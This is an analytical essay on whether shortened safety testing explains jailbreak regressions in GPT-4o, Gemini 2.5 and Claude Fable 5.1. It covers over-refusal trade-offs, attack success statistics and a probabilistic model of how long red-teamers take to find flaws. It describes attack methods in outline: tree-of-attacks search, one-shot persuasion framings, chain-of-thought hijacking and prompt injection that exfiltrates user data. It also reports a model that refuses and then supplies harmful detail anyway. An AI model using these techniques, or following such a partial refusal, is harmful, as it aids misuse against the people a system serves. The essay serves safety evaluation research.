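May 2024 was even less relevant to image generation. Some red-teamers that spring used a version of GPT-4o that could produce images, but OpenAI then had many months to change it. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company hired outside red-teamers specifically to test the image generator before its 2025 release and let them use jailbreaks. OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. The system avoided producing a forbidden image in 97.1% of cases with all safeguards active, and in 95.5% when it relied only on filters, without the chat model's refusals.

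Those refusals also raised the share of acceptable requests that the system wrongly refused from 5.9% to 14.4%. When OpenAI launched the generator, it was therefore balancing over-refusal against the remaining 2.9% of failures, which it already knew about.

The reported GPT-4o weaknesses that a longer test in May could have caught were in text and images, which were not new channels. OpenAI released the new channels only after further testing.

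### Too little time or too narrow a scope

Someone who blames rushed testing can reply that a developer knows for months that it is adding speech or image generation, so releasing the new channel untested is a failure of planning that a later launch date might have prevented. This is a fair point. OpenAI delayed the new voice mode partly to improve refusals, which would make little sense if extra time were useless for a new channel.

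But the reply holds only if the developer would have spent the extra time on the new channel. Testing can fall short because testers have too little time to carry out their plan or because the plan is too narrow. If a company planned to test speech in the fourth week but launched after the third, more time would have fixed the problem. If nobody had planned to test speech at all, the fourth week would probably have gone to more typed conversations, which might have made the results more precise but would still have covered only text.

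Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the testers planned to do next, which developers rarely publish. A cancelled test is good evidence that time was short, but an untested channel fits both explanations.

Channels still matter for newer models. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (May 2026) treats both language and type of input as factors that change how a model responds to attack. It reports overall jailbreak rates of 11.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14.7% for GPT-5, 33.4% for Qwen Omni and 41.2% for Pixtral Large, averaged over languages and types of input, and warns against treating performance in English as representative. A model with a low average jailbreak rate can still be weak in one channel, so testing its strongest channel for longer could make developers overconfident.

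OpenAI's later work on voice is a clearer example of a problem of scope. In July 2026 it introduced GPT-Live, a family of voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. For this launch, it wrote new safety tests around the ways people use voice, and ran them on both GPT-Live-1 and the models behind its existing Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) gives these results for requests about illicit behaviour:

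| Source of the spoken requests | Advanced Voice Mode: safe answers | GPT-Live-1: safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings from users | 74% | 97% |
| Artificial test cases | 63% | 97% |

In 2024, OpenAI's tests converted from text had found almost no unsafe answers from its new voice mode. Comparing the two sets of figures doesn't measure a decline, because OpenAI deliberately built the 2026 tests around weak spots in Advanced Voice Mode and compared against its latest version. Nor does it measure a gap between voice and text, since the card gives no matching text scores. But the figures do show how much the choice of test matters. Repeating the 2024 tests for another month would have measured a nearly perfect score more precisely, while difficult cases designed for voice revealed many unsafe answers.

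OpenAI also widened its red-teaming for GPT-Live. Testers started before the models had any safety training and came back for two more rounds as the safeguards improved. They tested the models without the surrounding filters, which could have hidden weaknesses, and included distorted audio in their tests. This testing took more time, but it also covered problems particular to speech.

OpenAI could not have done some of this testing before the first voice launch, whatever its budget. It could have written artificial voice tests in 2024, but the real recordings came from people who were already using the product and had agreed to share their conversations. OpenAI cautions that good results on artificial cases may not carry over to real use, where conversations are longer, requests are more ambiguous and some people keep pushing after a refusal.

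## Did Gemini 2.5 and later models become easier to jailbreak because they were meant to refuse less?

Google trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse fewer harmless requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller model in the family, then broke Google's content rules more often than the model it replaced. There is hardly any evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro became easier to jailbreak. The clearest regression is in a later model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, against which automated attacks succeeded about three times as often as against Claude Fable 5. Fewer refusals explain most of that rise for one kind of attack and much less for another.

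Jailbreak regressions might come from a developer's decision to make its models refuse less, rather than from rushed testing. A developer that makes this choice expects some extra harmful answers. Longer testing would measure the increase more exactly, but the developer has already decided to accept it.

### Answering more often and breaking more easily

A filter typically scores each message for how dangerous it looks and blocks everything above a cut-off. Refusal training doesn't give a model an explicit score, but suppose a model behaves as if it had one and refuses anything above 60. If the developer raises the cut-off to 70, the model answers more borderline requests, including many harmless medical questions and a few harmful requests, but it still ranks requests as well as before. If new training instead damages the scoring, a request for a phishing email might score 80 when the user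 asks plainly and 40 when the user claims to be training office staff. The model is then easier to trick, even though the cut-off is still 60.

Both changes raise the attack success rate, so both can produce a jailbreak regression. They also overlap, because an attacker facing a looser cut-off needs less of a disguise. One way to tell them apart is to split the rate into two parts:

attack success rate = share of attempts the model answers × share of those answers that are harmful

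Suppose the old model answers 50 of 100 attacks and 5 of the answers are harmful, while the new model answers 80 and 8 are harmful. The attack success rate rises from 5% to 8% because the new model answers more attacks, but one answer in ten is harmful for both models. If the new model had also answered 50 attacks and 8 of the answers were harmful, it would have become easier to trick.

The split can mislead because the 30 extra requests that the new model answers are not a random sample. The old model probably refused the most dangerous requests, so a higher share of harmful answers among these 30 would be unsurprising even if the new model were no easier to trick. Comparing the models only on requests that both answered avoids this problem.

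Another method is to send the same harmful requests with and without an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, reports that the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, averaged over the systems tested. If a new model gives more unsafe answers to plain requests but the gap between the two rates stays the same, it has probably become more permissive but not easier to trick. A small gap doesn't prove that a model resists attacks, though, since a model that answers every harmful request has a gap of zero. Three systems in the benchmark, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, perhaps because the odd wording of some attacks makes a model more likely to refuse.

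### Gemini 2.5 Pro: successful attacks but no comparison

Outside researchers easily jailbroke Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), published about seven months after the model's release, reports success rates from 44% to 99% on a standard set of harmful requests, depending on the attack. The most successful attack pads the harmful request with long stretches of harmless puzzle-solving. But the paper's other main targets were models from other companies, so these rates don't show whether 2.5 Pro was easier to jailbreak than its predecessor.

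Jailbreak results for Gemini 2.5 Flash depend heavily on the attack. *AutoRAN* (2025), which came out about a month after the model's preview, tested an automated attack that exploits a model's reasoning. The attack jailbroke Flash on the first try for 49 of 50 requests, and it jailbroke every other model in the study within ten tries, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Automating Deception* (2025) tested attacks that approach a forbidden subject gradually over several messages. Against Flash, 0.20% of the attacks seeking illegal content succeeded, and none of those seeking offensive content did. Neither result compares Flash with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

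Comparing jailbreak success rates for 2.5 Pro and an older Gemini from separate studies wouldn't show whether the newer model is easier to jailbreak, because the rates depend heavily on how success is judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks written in languages with little training data. The measured success rate was 96.0% when a program checked the answers for certain keywords and 2.7% when an AI judge read them under stricter instructions.

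Google did compare some of its models under the same attacks. Its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes automated red-teaming in which other Gemini models play the attacker and further models judge the answers. Attacks produced dangerous content from Gemini 1.5 Pro 43.5% of the time and from 2.5 Pro 24.3% of the time. The rate at which this testing caught the model being unhelpful also fell, from 8.9% to 6.1%. By Google's figures, 2.5 Pro was both more helpful and harder to attack successfully than 1.5 Pro. The comparison again omits Gemini 2.0 Pro.

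Google's standard content tests are less reassuring. In May 2025 Google reported that the updated 2.5 Pro's text responses broke Google's content rules 8.6 percentage points less often than 1.5 Pro's. In the technical report, after Google had widened the tests, the improvement in English text was only 0.9 points. Because both comparisons were with 1.5 Pro, a small regression from 2.0 Pro could easily have gone unmeasured.

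The evidence that 2.5 Pro became easier to jailbreak is therefore weak. In May, Google listed over-refusal and a preachy tone as the model's two main safety limitations, so Google, at least, doesn't seem to have thought it had made the model too permissive.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash: a regression that Google published

The evidence for Flash is better because Google compared it directly with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) gives these changes, in percentage points, for the preview it released in April and the general release in June:

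| Automated test | April preview | June release |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations, text | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Rule violations, several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Rule violations, images with text answers | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Following instructions while staying safe | +30.1 | +33.5 |

Google said it had trained Gemini 2.5 to answer as accurately as possible and to give fewer unhelpful responses, including to requests that earlier models might have wrongly refused. Its staff reviewed the answers flagged by automated tests and found that the extra violations were overwhelmingly false alarms or "not egregious". The real violations mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work, such as historical fiction. A separate team tested the models with prompts the developers hadn't seen and found that 2.5 Flash performed about as safely as 2.0 Flash.

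The card gives no examples or counts from the staff review, so outsiders can't check how many violations were false alarms. But the explanation fits what happened with earlier models. According to *Gemini 2.5*, Google thought the 2.0 models were substantially safer than the 1.5 models but refused too many harmless requests. Compared with Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash had 12.7 points fewer violations in English text and scored 13.2 points lower on helpfulness. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 8.2 points fewer violations than 1.5 Flash and scored 13.6 points higher on helpfulness. Google gave up about a third of the safety gain in text to reverse the loss of helpfulness.

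The size of the regression is uncertain. Subtracting the technical report's figures for 2.0 Flash from those for 2.5 Flash gives increases of 4.5 points for English text, 8.9 for other languages and 1.2 for images. The card's figures for the June release are 8.7, 1.55 and 12.9, respectively. All six are increases, so the direction is fairly certain, but the largest increase is in other languages in the report and in images in the card.

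These tests mostly measure whether a model follows content rules, so a rise in violations doesn't show that Flash became easier to trick. Google's automated red-teaming is closer to a jailbreak test, and there dangerous answers rose only from 25.2% for 2.0 Flash to 26.9% for 2.5 Flash. The two sets of tests use different prompts and judges, so their results can't be subtracted from each other. Still, a large rise on the standard tests and a small one in red-teaming is what we would expect from a model that refuses less.

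Flash also became more resistant to prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. In Google's test, the hidden instructions told the model to send a user's private information to the attacker. The tree-of-attacks method, which tries many wordings and refines the most promising ones, succeeded 98.4% of the time against 2.0 Flash and 53.6% against 2.5 Flash. Google attributes the improvement to new training against such attacks. Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak because the user isn't the attacker, but the result shows that a developer can make a model answer more requests and still train it to resist a particular attack better.

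Results from later Gemini models suggest that a model can refuse less without producing more violations. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that text violations were 3.1 points lower and unjustified refusals 10.4 points lower than for 2.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* reports that violations fell by 8.14 points but unjustified refusals rose slightly, an increase the company attributes to the model's greater caution on sensitive topics. Google DeepMind reported that violations fell again with Gemini 3.6 Flash, while unjustified refusals remained low.

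In terms of the earlier comparison, Google sometimes moved the cut-off and sometimes improved the scoring. A decision to refuse less therefore doesn't fully explain why a model gives more harmful answers, because the result also depends on how well the developer carries out that decision.

### Claude Fable 5.1: the newest model did worst

The best test of whether looser refusal explains the regressions comes from outside Google. Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models through the API in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I). From oldest to newest, the models were Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5, and Fable 5.1. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026.

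Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from insults and privacy violations to malware and child abuse. An uncensored open-weight model played the attacker. It used two methods against all three targets:

- **Tree search** is the same tree-of-attacks method that Google used. The attacking model writes several versions of a request, sees how the target responds, drops the weak versions and develops the stronger ones, up to three levels deep.
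- **One-shot persuasion** rewrites the request once, using a tactic such as an appeal to authority or a hypothetical case. The attacking model gets no feedback and no second try.

Each model faced 15,652 attacks, with each kind of attack used once on every request. A scoring model flagged apparent successes, and five judge models from different companies then reviewed them. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of the five judges rated the answer harmful.

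| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks, success rate | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Under tree search, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are almost equally safe when attempts that got no reply are excluded. Fable 5 looks much safer when those attempts are included, almost entirely because it replied less often.

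Much of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under tree search also comes from how often each model replied. Dividing each model's success rate over all attempts by its rate over answered attempts shows that Fable 5 replied to about 52% of tree-search attacks and Fable 5.1 to about 73%. If Fable 5.1 had replied only as often as Fable 5, and the share of its answers that were harmful had stayed the same, its success rate would have been about 6.2%, which removes roughly two thirds of the gap.

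The same calculation for persuasion lowers Fable 5.1's rate only from 7.63% to about 5.8%, which is still nearly 14 times Fable 5's rate. Franco concludes that the tree-search result is largely due to the model refusing less and that the persuasion result is a real loss of resistance.

That conclusion is slightly premature, because each model's rate covers only the requests it answered, and the two models answered different sets. Fable 5 left about 39% of the persuasion attacks unanswered, and Fable 5.1 replied to at least half of those, or about 19% of all persuasion attacks. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to under 8% of the attacks, and all of those answers could in principle have been to attacks that Fable 5 left unanswered. Comparing only the requests that both models answered would settle this.

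The result for Opus 4.8 makes this possibility less likely. Opus 4.8 replied to about 98% of persuasion attacks, more than Fable 5.1 did, but gave harmful answers less than half as often. Replying to nearly everything therefore isn't enough to produce Fable 5.1's rate of harmful answers.

This study counts any returned text as a "reply", even "I can't help with that", and counts blank responses as unanswered. Some blanks may have come from Anthropic's filters rather than the model's own refusals. Willison quotes an Anthropic announcement that the API would return a reason for refusal when the filters flag a request. The source of the blanks matters because Anthropic loosened those filters before it released Fable 5.1.

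### How far can the study's numbers be trusted?

The biggest weakness is that Fable 5.1 faced a different attacker. Franco attacked the two older models with an uncensored Qwen3-32B, then attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with an uncensored Qwen3.8-27B because the first attacker was no longer the strongest available. A better attacker would make Fable 5.1 look worse than it is. For tree search, the model that scores attempts during the attack also changed.

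Attacking models can also distort such comparisons by refusing to write attacks. In *ADVERSA* (2026), which ran only five conversations per target, the attacker refused three times to write an attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini faced fewer attacks and looked more resistant. Franco avoided this problem by using uncensored attackers, but they can still differ in skill.

Franco argues that a better attacker should have helped persuasion and tree search about equally, but nearly all the extra success among answered attempts came from persuasion. However, a more skilled attacker could help persuasion more, because one-shot persuasion depends on writing a good argument the first time, while tree search lets a weaker writer revise after failed attempts. Franco also notes that success on child-safety requests under tree search fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1. This is better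 evidence, since a stronger attacker wouldn't make a target safer, but it shows only that the attacker doesn't explain every change.

Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would answer the question, but Franco hasn't done this and is confident only in the direction of the change. Judge choice is a smaller problem. Fable 5 did best whether Franco required one judge or all five to call an answer harmful. When all five had to agree, the rates were 0.82% for Fable 5 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1, an even larger ratio. The order of the other two models depends on the rule, with Opus 4.8 doing worst if one or two judges are enough to count an answer as harmful.

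### Did Anthropic intend Fable 5.1 to refuse less?

Anthropic loosened its filters deliberately and said so. When it launched Fable 5, it wrote that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that it would work to reduce false alarms. When a filter flagged a request, Anthropic's own apps switched to the less capable Opus 4.8 for the answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a change in August that cut these switches for biology by about 85%. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity filters with Fable 5.1. This was partly because Anthropic now let the public model look for vulnerabilities in source code. The filters still blocked attempts to write exploits.

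These changes could account for some of the extra replies in Franco's study. But the harmful answers increased mostly in areas that filters for biology and hacking have little to do with. Across both attacks, the success rate on cybersecurity requests rose from 0.28% for Fable 5 to 1.17% for Fable 5.1. The success rate of one-shot persuasion rose from 0.5% to 15.7% on criminal and economic requests, and from 0.6% to 11.3% on ethical and social ones, such as insults and hate speech. Psychological manipulation had the highest rate of any subcategory, at 45.6% across both attacks.

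The model itself had also changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 compares it with earlier models on plain harmful requests, in seven languages and without the production filters:

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, no harmful help given (API) | 96.94% | 94.67% |
| Harmless requests refused (API) | 0.01% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, no harmful help given (Claude.ai) | 99.54% | 99.53% |
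| Harmless requests refused (Claude.ai) | 0.59% | 0.34% |

On the API, harmful help rose from about 3% to about 5% of requests, while wrongful refusals were practically zero for both models. This counts against the idea that Anthropic deliberately traded some safety for fewer wrongful refusals, although a test on which both models score near zero couldn't show much improvement. Anthropic also doesn't present the extra harmful help as a policy. It calls the results mixed and names areas for further work.

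Anthropic's figures also show that the regression depends on how people use the model. The two models scored almost the same on Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own safety instructions to each conversation. Businesses that use the API have to supply such instructions themselves.

The system card supports Franco's finding about persuasion in two ways, neither of which depends on the attacking model he used. Anthropic's reviewers thought Fable 5.1 was somewhat more susceptible to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate than Mythos 5 (the same model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards). For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user called this an academic exercise. The reviewers also saw the model refuse a request and then supply related details. In one case, it refused to give a drug dose for injection but then described how to inject more safely.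 Franco found a similar pattern in answers that all five judges had called harmful. One began by refusing to help with emotional abuse and then listed manipulation tactics for the user "to recognise".

Anthropic grades strictly and notes that many of the answers it flagged discouraged drug use. A list of tactics can also help a victim recognise them. Both tests therefore count as harmful some advice that a reasonable developer might allow, and that part of the regression would be a disagreement about policy.

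### Could looser refusal have side effects that longer testing would reveal?

Defenders of the rushed-testing explanation can accept that a developer meant to loosen refusals and still blame shortened testing. They might say that the developer intended the model to answer more medical questions and fiction requests but didn't intend to make it easier to persuade, and that testing is meant to find such side effects.

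Training a model to refuse less could make it easier to jailbreak. To reduce over-refusal, a developer can train a model on sensitive requests where the context makes an answer appropriate, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a bank employee asking how fraud works. The model should learn to weigh the context, but it may learn to accept any plausible reason, which is what persuasion attacks supply. Fable 5.1's weak spots fit this account, since a user can invent a professional reason to ask about manipulation or white-collar crime much more easily than one to ask about abusing a child. But Anthropic doesn't describe training Fable 5.1 this way, so this explanation is a guess. Gemini models are also vulnerable to persuasion. In *LJ-Bench* (2026), five persuasion techniques worked nearly as well as an attack that keeps revising its wording, across all the Gemini models tested.

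A developer could check for this side effect quickly. One-shot persuasion needs only one attempt per request, so at ten seconds each, Franco's whole set of 7,826 would take less than a day to run in sequence. The test would have to cover the right subjects, though. The contractors that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards concentrated on cybersecurity:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.
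- 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that obtained useful information for 2 of 100 dual-use queries and none of 100 harmful ones.

This testing was substantial, and its results agree with Franco's low rates for hacking. Another month of the same testing would have revealed little about fraud or emotional abuse. As with GPT-4o's voice tests, what testers cover can matter more than how long they have.

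Both companies had also noticed a decline before the final release. Anthropic had measured the drop on harmful requests, and its reviewers had described the weakness to framing. Google had measured more violations in the April preview of Flash than in 2.0 Flash, and the increase in text violations roughly doubled over the two months before the June release. When Google wrote its technical report, it had not arranged outside safety testing of the Flash models, because it reserves such testing for its most capable models.

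The argument about side effects is stronger for weaknesses that people can find only by careful reading. Anthropic's reviewers found the problem with framing by reading transcripts of long conversations, in which the model sometimes helped before it knew what the user wanted or relaxed a limit it had already set. This work is harder to speed up than automated tests that replay stored prompts, so a company that cut its testing schedule from a month to a week might keep all its automated scores but lose most of this review.

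## Would more testing time have found the jailbreaks?

More testing time would have made little difference for many jailbreaks. Experts have broken several leading systems in less than a working day, so one week is long enough to find such flaws. Other flaws are so rare that testers would probably miss them even in eight weeks. The public finds these after launch because it spends far more hours using the systems than any team of testers can. Extra weeks matter most for flaws that are moderately hard to find, and the best-documented examples come from Anthropic's tests of its filters.

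### A simple model of the search

Suppose that a flaw takes *m* tester-hours to find on average and that testers spend *H* hours looking for it. If every hour has the same small chance of success, the chance that they miss the flaw is

exp(−*H*/*m*)

This is the formula from the Wren example, with hours in place of attempts. The testers miss the flaw 37% of the time when *H* equals *m*, and 5% of the time when *H* is three times *m*.

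The table below uses invented numbers for illustration. Ten testers each work 40 hours a week, for a total of 400 hours in one week and 3,200 in eight. After launch, the public spends 1,000 hours a day on attacks.

| Average time to find the flaw | Missed after one week | Missed after eight weeks | Average time for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | practically never | practically never | 10 minutes |
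| 100 hours | 2% | practically never | 2.4 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 67% | 4% | 1 day |
| 10,000 hours | 96% | 73% | 10 days |
| 100,000 hours | 99.6% | 97% | 100 days |

The company doesn't need the team to find the 7-hour flaw, because one tester working alone for a week would miss it only 0.3% of the time.

Seven extra weeks of testing reduce the chance of missing the 1,000-hour flaw by 63 percentage points, but the reduction is only 2 points for the 100-hour flaw and 3 points for the 100,000-hour flaw. The benefit peaks at 65 points for a flaw that takes about 1,350 hours to find. So to judge whether a company's cut from eight weeks of testing to one mattered, we need to know roughly how hard the flaw was to find.

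The table covers a single flaw, but a real model probably has many. Suppose it has 100 unrelated flaws, each taking 100,000 hours to find. In eight weeks the testers find about three, and the company fixes them. The public needs to find only one of the remaining 97, which takes about a day, the same as it would have taken without the eight weeks of testing.

It therefore matters whether a hundred jailbreaks come from a hundred flaws or from one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a technical report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, warns that dividing the cost of a search by the number of jailbreaks found hides this difference. If the jailbreaks are all minor variants of one attack, an attacker will find it harder to hit on any of them, because they are close together instead of spread out. The developer may also be able to remove them all with one fix.

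### Where the model goes wrong

The formula assumes that the chance of success is the same every hour. Real testers' chances rise as they learn from attempts that nearly worked and fall as they run out of ideas.

The team also doesn't know how hard the flaw is to find. Suppose it is equally likely to take an average of 1,000 or 100,000 hours of testing. The team then has a 17% chance of finding it in the first week. If eight weeks pass without success, the flaw is almost certainly the harder one, and the chance of finding it in the ninth week is under 2%. An extra week therefore tends to be worth less after a long search than after a short one.

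The formula also assumes that testers work independently. Ten people who have read the same papers and worked for the same contractor may all try the same tricks. If they duplicate each other completely, they do the work of one person, and the chance of missing the 1,000-hour flaw after eight weeks rises from 4% to 73%. Hiring people with different backgrounds could then help more than adding weeks. If a flaw appears only in a language that none of the testers speaks, more time for the same team won't help.

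### How long experts take

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published some of the few measurements of how long it takes to find a jailbreak. Its testers needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system for biological misuse and more than 7 hours to jailbreak another. Davies found that times differed between companies as well as between kinds of request. Some recent models took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours.

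OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a similar time for hacking. UK AISI's experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had given them, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards.

If these times are close to the true averages, one competent tester would nearly always find such a jailbreak within a week. But each time comes from a single search, and the testers may have been lucky. Under the simple model, one success after 7 hours is consistent with an average of about 2 to 280 hours (a 95% confidence interval). If the average were 280 hours, a team of ten would miss the flaw 24% of the time in one week and almost never in eight weeks. Luck is unlikely to explain all the results, though, because the institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

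Search times also depend on the searcher's skill and access. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of the safeguards, let it read the safety monitors' reasoning and switched off some protections so that testers could examine the others separately. The public has no such access. Expert search times are therefore a better guide to what testers can find in a given period than to how soon outsiders will find the same flaw.

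Davies calls time a rough metric, and one reason is that it depends partly on the developer's own work. The institute says the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into developing, testing and deploying them. In data from a public attack competition, more capable models were barely harder to attack, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A developer with a spare month might therefore gain more from building another layer of protection, which makes every later search slower, than from looking for flaws in the existing layers.

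Some flaws take almost no effort to find. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. Anyone who had kept the old prompt could have tried it in minutes, so a short testing window is a poor explanation for this flaw.

A week was also long enough to find GPT-4o's weakness to image attacks and Claude Fable 5.1's weakness to persuasion, if someone tried those attacks on those subjects.

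### Anthropic's private bounty and public challenge

Constitutional Classifiers have undergone much longer searches for jailbreaks. These are filters that Anthropic trains on AI-generated examples. The examples are based on a written list of rules for what the filters should allow and block.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a private bounty programme for attacking an early version of the classifiers. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers. About 183 actively took part over two months. They could earn up to $15,000 for finding one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

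Nobody managed it, though participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic calculated the estimate from usage logs and calibrated it against the hours participants reported, which may have made it too high.

The early version that participants attacked was too strict to sell. It would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, including a great deal of harmless material. The result is good evidence that very strict filters are hard to beat, but it can't show how long a usable product would withstand attacks.

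Anthropic then ran a public challenge from February 3 to 10, 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. They had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. It considered another participant's jailbreak borderline because that jailbreak needed changes for some questions and hints for the last one.

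| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 183 active | 339 |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Questions to answer | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | 1, plus 1 borderline |

These numbers don't establish that the crowd found what selected testers couldn't. If both systems were equally hard to jailbreak and a universal jailbreak took 3,700 hours on average, the private participants would still have had a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. Counting the borderline jailbreak lowers the average to 1,850 hours and that chance to 8%. That would be harder to attribute to luck, but the tests also differed in ways that could explain the gap.

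Feedback was one of them. In the public challenge, an automated grader judged whether each answer was detailed enough. For most of the private programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed and try once more. Anthropic points out that real attackers have neither kind of feedback, since they can check dangerous instructions only by following them. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged during the challenge, whereas it could update them after an attack on a real product.

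The private programme also shows that logged hours can overstate how much time participants spent looking for real flaws. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants mainly exploited the grading. They reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or produced very long answers that earned points through length. Hours spent this way add to *H* but don't make anyone more likely to find a way through the filters.

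The number of successes also depends on the rule for counting them. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Under that rule, participants found a serious weakness about every 520 hours. They found none under a stricter rule that required answers to match the unprotected model's detail, because no report had more than five such answers. A company can therefore make its safeguards look much harder to break by setting a stricter rule for success.

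One report in the private programme looked like a universal jailbreak but came from an error in how Anthropic had connected the filter to the model. The error let users receive up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words) after the filter had flagged an answer. No amount of testing the filter on its own would have revealed this.

### Serious flaws can take more than a thousand hours

Tests of later versions of the filters give a better idea of how often a long search succeeds. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions and counts a flaw as high-risk if it gets usable answers to more than five of eight questions. In the version the paper recommends for commercial use, red-teamers found one such flaw in about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, and it did not get usable answers to all eight questions.

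The paper gives 30 hours as the discovery time for that flaw. This figure leaves out everyone who searched and found nothing, so it doesn't show that 30 hours of testing is usually enough. The total of 1,736 hours, almost 60 times larger, is closer to *m* in the model. The UK institute's times are less affected by this problem because its testers succeeded against every system.

Under the model, the value of a longer testing window differs greatly between these results. The table uses the total effort behind each find as a rough estimate of *m* and assumes the same team of ten.

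| What testers were looking for | Hours per find | Missed after one week | Missed after eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal hacking jailbreak, GPT-5.5 | 6 | practically never | practically never |
| Universal biological jailbreak, the later UK-tested system | 7 | practically never | practically never |
| High-risk flaw, Anthropic's recommended filters | 1,736 | 79% | 16% |
| Universal jailbreak, Anthropic's public challenge | 3,700 | 90% | 42% |

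Each row is based on one find, so the numbers are only rough. The tests also used different targets, definitions and kinds of tester. Still, flaws in Anthropic's filters fall in the range where seven more weeks of testing would make them much more likely to be found. If a company with defences this strong cuts its testing to a week and the public then finds a jailbreak in a few days, the cut is a plausible reason the testers missed it.

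Cunningham and colleagues also report a jailbreak for which the number of weeks of testing could matter more than the total hours. Against one version of the filters, this universal jailbreak took 100 hours to find. Ten testers can work 100 hours in less than two days, but they may not be able to divide up an attack that depends on one person building on earlier failures. At 40 hours a week, that person would need two and a half weeks, so a one-week testing window could miss the attack however many testers the company hired.

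This is a good argument for longer testing windows, but it doesn't apply to most of the attacks in the paper. Red-teamers reported that four universal jailbreaks against the previous generation of filters took an average of 27 hours each. One person with the right skills could find an attack like that in a week.

A company could also test a new filter on an old model for months before a launch. Anthropic ran its public challenge on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had already released. Cunningham and colleagues compared filters that protected different models, and they thought the difference in models had little effect on the comparison because the whole system's robustness depends mostly on the filter. The final weeks before launch matter more for finding flaws in the new model's own refusals and errors in how the model and filters work together.

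### What a crowd adds

The 339 volunteers in the public challenge spent about 530 hours a day on attacks. Ten full-time testers would need more than nine weeks to match one week of that work. At the invented rate of 1,000 hours a day, the public would exceed eight weeks of the team's work in a little over three days.

When outsiders break a model within days of launch, the number of people trying is therefore a serious alternative explanation to rushed testing. A company can test for two months, fix everything it finds and still see a new jailbreak in the first week. The public also brings a greater variety of languages, interests and odd ideas than any team, so the hours people spend may duplicate less work. Anthropic's results can't separate the effect of this variety from the effect of the number of hours.

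How soon a jailbreak appears after launch is weak evidence of which explanation is right. Suppose the public makes 1,000 hours of attempts a day. A jailbreak that appears in the first ten minutes was probably easy to find, and a one-week test should have found it. One that appears after a day or two was likely moderately hard to find, and a longer test could have caught it. One that takes three months was probably beyond any realistic testing period. The evidence is weak because nobody outside the company knows how many users are attacking the model, and a lucky user can find a rare flaw on the first day.

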